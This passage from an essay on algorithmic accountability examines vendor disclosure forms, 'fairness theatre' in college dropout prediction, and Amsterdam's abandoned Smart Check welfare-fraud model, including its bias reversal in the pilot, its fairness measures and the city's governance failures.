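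This could matter even for a letter as simple as Ana's. The advice "Earn 8 more" is written for applicants who think of their income as their own. If a family pools its earnings and debts, the useful advice might be about which member should apply. A study of applicants who live alone would not reveal this.

Existing methods can also fail in languages their designers didn't consider. One of Okolo and Lin's participants tried LIME and SHAP on translations into Ugandan languages and found that both methods missed too much to show whether the model had handled gender correctly. Effoduh (2024), in *A Global South Perspective on Explainable AI*, argues for explanations rooted in the place where people will use them.

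The main remedy is to fund studies elsewhere and let local researchers choose the questions. Eight of Okolo and Lin's 12 participants had involved users or other stakeholders in choosing a problem to work on, so this is feasible. But the direct users were often officials or bankers, and several participants found it hard to involve the people ultimately affected, such as those who did or didn't receive aid.

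### When a vendor holds the evidence

Ana's lender can look up why she scored 32 because it wrote its own formula, but many organisations buy their systems and can't do this. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) cites a US senator's statement that federal agencies bought more than half of their AI tools from commercial vendors. The researchers Brauneis and Goodman sent records requests to 42 US agencies and found that the agencies had no access to basic information, such as which inputs a system used. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes that study and examines an attempt to solve the problem.

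A coalition of US state and local governments now asks AI vendors to answer 23 standard questions about their systems. Kuehnert and colleagues read 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 vendors and officials. Officials wanted evidence about risks, while vendors often treated the form as marketing and worried about lawsuits and competitors. The vendors' answers often lacked the detail about design and testing that a buyer needs, and a city can't use marketing claims to explain a refusal. The coalition mainly checks that vendors have completed the forms, leaving each government to judge the answers. The forms did help start conversations.

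Some vendors refuse requests for information. In Denmark, NNIT declined to give Amnesty International details of its contracts for welfare fraud-control algorithms, citing confidentiality, according to an account published by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

A buyer who can't see inside a model may try to correct its outputs. Colleges use early warning systems to predict which students may drop out, so that advisers can contact them. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tried six ways of making results fairer in a research version of such a system. They used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario and treated the model as if a vendor controlled it.

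The adjustments moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing the gaps. The researchers had set up two of them to classify groups as disadvantaged based on their size, and these two ended up favouring groups already doing well. Small, marginalised groups remained poorly served.

McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for adjustments that make the figures on a dashboard look equal but leave students no better off. Suppose a college flags 40 of 100 students in one group and 20 of 100 in another. To close the gap, it removes ten students from the first list and adds ten to the second, leaving 30 on each. If six of the ten it removes needed help, but only one of the ten it adds does, the dashboard shows equal rates while the college reaches five fewer struggling students and sends five more unnecessary warnings. The adviser still can't tell students why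 the system flagged them.

Better technical methods can't recover evidence that a vendor withholds. Trade-secret rules can force some disclosure to a regulator or court, but a buyer has the most influence before it signs the contract. A useful condition would be: "Before purchase, the vendor shall let the buyer submit 1,000 test records, change any input and see the new score." A small college may have too little bargaining power to insist on this. If the US coalition's more than 600 member organisations jointly refused to buy without such a test, vendors would have a strong reason to agree. Kuehnert and colleagues similarly recommend combining the forms with hands-on or independent testing.

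One Dutch municipality has avoided much of the problem by using a different kind of system. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes Avola, a tool that turns the law on welfare eligibility into rules. Legal experts check the rules, and caseworkers consult the results when making decisions. The evidence for each rule is a law that anyone can read. This approach works only where the law already spells out the decision. It would not work for predicting whether someone will repay a loan, because no law lists the signs to look for.

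### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built its own welfare model, so no vendor could withhold evidence from the city. It chose a readable model, tested it for bias and consulted welfare recipients, but the project still failed. The reasons are unusually well documented because the city gave several versions of the model to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, which worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) finds comparatively few independent evaluations of the systems that public bodies actually use.

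Amsterdam started designing the model, Smart Check, in 2019. At the time, caseworkers passed suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and be right more often. It also wanted to protect people from debt, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025).

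Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input. Ana's formula does the same, but in this kind of model a contribution can follow a curve instead of a straight line. Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, including their assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. It left out sex, nationality and age, and its designers tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. But anyone who could see that the model used the number of addresses would still have to ask, as with Ana, whether it should use it.

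The city then had to decide what a fair model would be. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's results on four measures.

| Measure | Dutch (%) | Non-Dutch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants the model flagged | 34.6 | 53.0 |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all applicants | 13.7 | 17.7 |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6 | 33.3 |
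| Wrong flags, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9 | 43.9 |

Dutch applicants did worse on the third measure and non-Dutch applicants on the other three. The city chose to equalise wrong flags as a share of all applicants, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. This is a reasonable aim, but it has an awkward consequence. For each group,

wrong flags among all applicants = chance of a wrong flag for someone with nothing to investigate × share of applicants with nothing to investigate

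The figures imply that investigators would have found nothing wrong with 53.0 percent of the Dutch applicants and 40.3 percent of the non-Dutch applicants. If the city had met its definition of fairness by lowering the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged to 13.7 percent, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34 percent chance of being flagged (13.7 ÷ 40.3), compared with 26 percent for a Dutch applicant.

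To reduce the gap, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases with real problems, they gave more weight to people of Western nationality and less to people of non-Western nationality. Among cases without problems, they did the reverse. This worked in tests, but the bias returned in a different form when the city tried the model on real applications in 2023.

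| | More likely to get a wrong flag, by nationality | More likely to get a wrong flag, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, in tests | Non-Dutch, by 30 percent | Men, by 14 percent |
| Reweighted model, in tests | About equal | Men, about as before |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22 percent |

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model led to more investigations, not fewer, and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. Lighthouse Reports attributes the increase partly to the threshold for flagging an application. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. Suppose a model catches 70 percent of the applications that need investigating and wrongly flags 25 percent of the rest. If half of all applications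 need investigating, 74 percent of its flags are right. If only 7 percent do, it flags 28 percent of all applications, and only 17 percent of its flags are right. Raising the threshold would have been an easy improvement.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Chance may have played a part, depending on how common wrong flags were. Suppose half of the applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of the men and 18.3 percent of the women, a fair model would produce a gap that large about 8 percent of the time. If those rates were 30 and 36.6 percent, it would do so only about 0.5 percent of the time.

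The measurements may also have been biased. Only an investigator can establish that a flag was wrong, and Lighthouse Reports found that these judgements were open to interpretation. Suppose the model flags 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applicants, and half of each group have a real problem. If investigators are stricter with the non-Dutch group and find fault with 60 of them, only 40 of those flags count as wrong, compared with 50 for the Dutch. The model would then seem unfair to the Dutch because investigators were prejudiced against foreigners. There is no direct evidence of this, but it would also fit the pattern among caseworkers. Having two investigators separately judge a sample of files, without seeing the applicants' nationality, would have helped to settle the question.

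People on welfare had objected long before these results. Officials presented the plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others. After two more meetings, the city removed some of the algorithm's inputs, including age. But in March 2022, before the first test for bias, the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It considered the algorithm disproportionate because only around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued the experiment.

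Amsterdam's elected city council had even less say. Its members learned of the pilot in the month the city had planned to start it, after years of work.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. The team wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve the model, but couldn't say for certain that it didn't discriminate. Groot Wassink later told the city council that if he had defended a biased algorithm, "there would have been parties who would have rightly criticized me". This is a good example of accountability, since he had to answer to people who could judge the results. The readable model made outside scrutiny easier, but the project ended because of the count of wrong flags in each group.

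The city's public record is less impressive. In the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025, the city lists Smart Check as out of use and omits the pilot's results, but still claims that it treats groups more equally than staff do and is better at choosing whom to investigate. On Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam*, the city credits the Participation Council with "valuable input" but doesn't mention that the Participation Council wanted the project stopped. According to the city government (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024), the city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that the participation system wasn't working properly. The decision doesn't mention Smart Check, so there is no evidence of a connection.

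### Testing without demographic data

Amsterdam's welfare department doesn't ask for or record applicants' origin or religion, according to a draft letter from Gemeente Amsterdam to councillors. It does this to protect applicants from prejudice, but the practice also makes prejudice harder to detect. The city could compare applicants by nationality instead, but nationality is a poor guide to ethnic background.

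A fairness test that compares only Dutch and non-Dutch applicants can miss a higher error rate among Dutch citizens whose parents were migrants. For example, a model might wrongly flag 10 percent of 600 Dutch citizens whose families have always lived in the country, and 22 percent of 200 whose parents were migrants. That is 60 + 44 = 104 people, or 13 percent of all 800 Dutch citizens. If the model also wrongly flagged 13 percent of non-Dutch applicants, the test would show no gap. This risk is serious in the Netherlands, where the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud in an earlier scandal over childcare benefits. Most of those parents were migrants or children of migrants.

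The same problem affects tests of explanations. Ana's lender, for example, never asks about sex. US lenders generally may not ask about race or sex, except for mortgages, where the law requires most lenders to ask. The mortgage exception shows that legislators can remove this obstacle. The EU's Digital Omnibus has also made it easier for deployers to use sensitive data to look for discrimination.

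But permission doesn't make the information safe to hand over. A welfare applicant who has read about the childcare scandal may reasonably refuse to tell the city their ethnicity. The data would be better left with a body that doesn't decide anyone's benefits. Van der Sangen reports in *Study on fair algorithms for policy-making* that a study of fair algorithms on behalf of Amsterdam used databases held by the national statistics office. A statistics office could also do the matching that an ombudsman might do for Ana's lender, without having to rely on volunteers.

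Journalists used a similar arrangement for Smart Check. The city couldn't legally give them applicants' files, so Lighthouse Reports designed the tests, and the city ran them and returned totals. This let outsiders find that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents, which the city hadn't checked. The method took a lot of time, and the journalists had to trust the city's numbers. An independent body that ran the tests itself would avoid that problem. The city also couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Saving the exact data and model from each test would make results easier to reproduce.

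### Deciding not to build

Some critics didn't want Smart Check even in an improved form. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected to using data about past behaviour to judge what citizens will do. Amnesty International and some welfare recipients think public bodies shouldn't use AI at all for decisions about people's lives, such as those in social services. The Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit is more moderate and accepts profiling welfare recipients, but only under strict conditions and without using protected characteristics.

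Some people object that a system shouldn't exist in its current form. No explanation could answer that objection, because it isn't about how well people understand the system. Courts sometimes agree with it. In 2020 a court in The Hague found that SyRI, a Dutch system for identifying possible welfare fraud, violated the right to respect for private life.

The main counterargument is that the alternative to AI may be no better. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, whose errors fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said that going back was also a decision. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council answered that her group had always said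 the existing system was discriminatory.

Berkers and Chen are right that cancelling a biased model doesn't make the old process fair, but a city can reject the model and still reform its staff's work. It could test caseworkers' decisions for bias every year, as it tested the model's. It could also choose some applications to investigate at random, which would give everyone with a correct application the same chance of being selected. However, if 3 in 100 applications are fraudulent, 70 random checks would find only about two fraudulent ones. Amsterdam has promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times.

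Cost alone doesn't settle the question. The city estimated that it spent about 500,000 euros on Smart Check, plus 35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte. It had hoped to save 2.4 million a year, so the model would have paid for itself in under three months if it had worked. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, recalled a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person. A fair comparison would have included that option from the start.

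Organisations can use algorithms for some tasks and not others. Gemeente Amsterdam (2023) argued that abandoning algorithms entirely was neither possible nor desirable, giving the example of cars that scan number plates to check whether drivers have paid for parking. A driver can dispute a parking charge with a receipt, but people have no similar document to prove that they are unlikely to commit fraud.

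Amsterdam had no point at which anyone other than the project's supporters could reject it. Better technique couldn't have provided one, and adding it would have required few resources. A city could adopt the rule: "Before staff start work on a model, the elected council must vote on whether to build it, after reading advice from the people it would affect and at least one alternative that doesn't use AI." Councillors might still have approved Smart Check, but they would have had to explain publicly why they disagreed with the Participation Council, while the project could still be abandoned without wasting anyone's work.

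De Zwart suggested building a different algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. It would also make mistakes and use personal data, so it would need tests for bias and a separate vote. But a person it wrongly selected would get an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.
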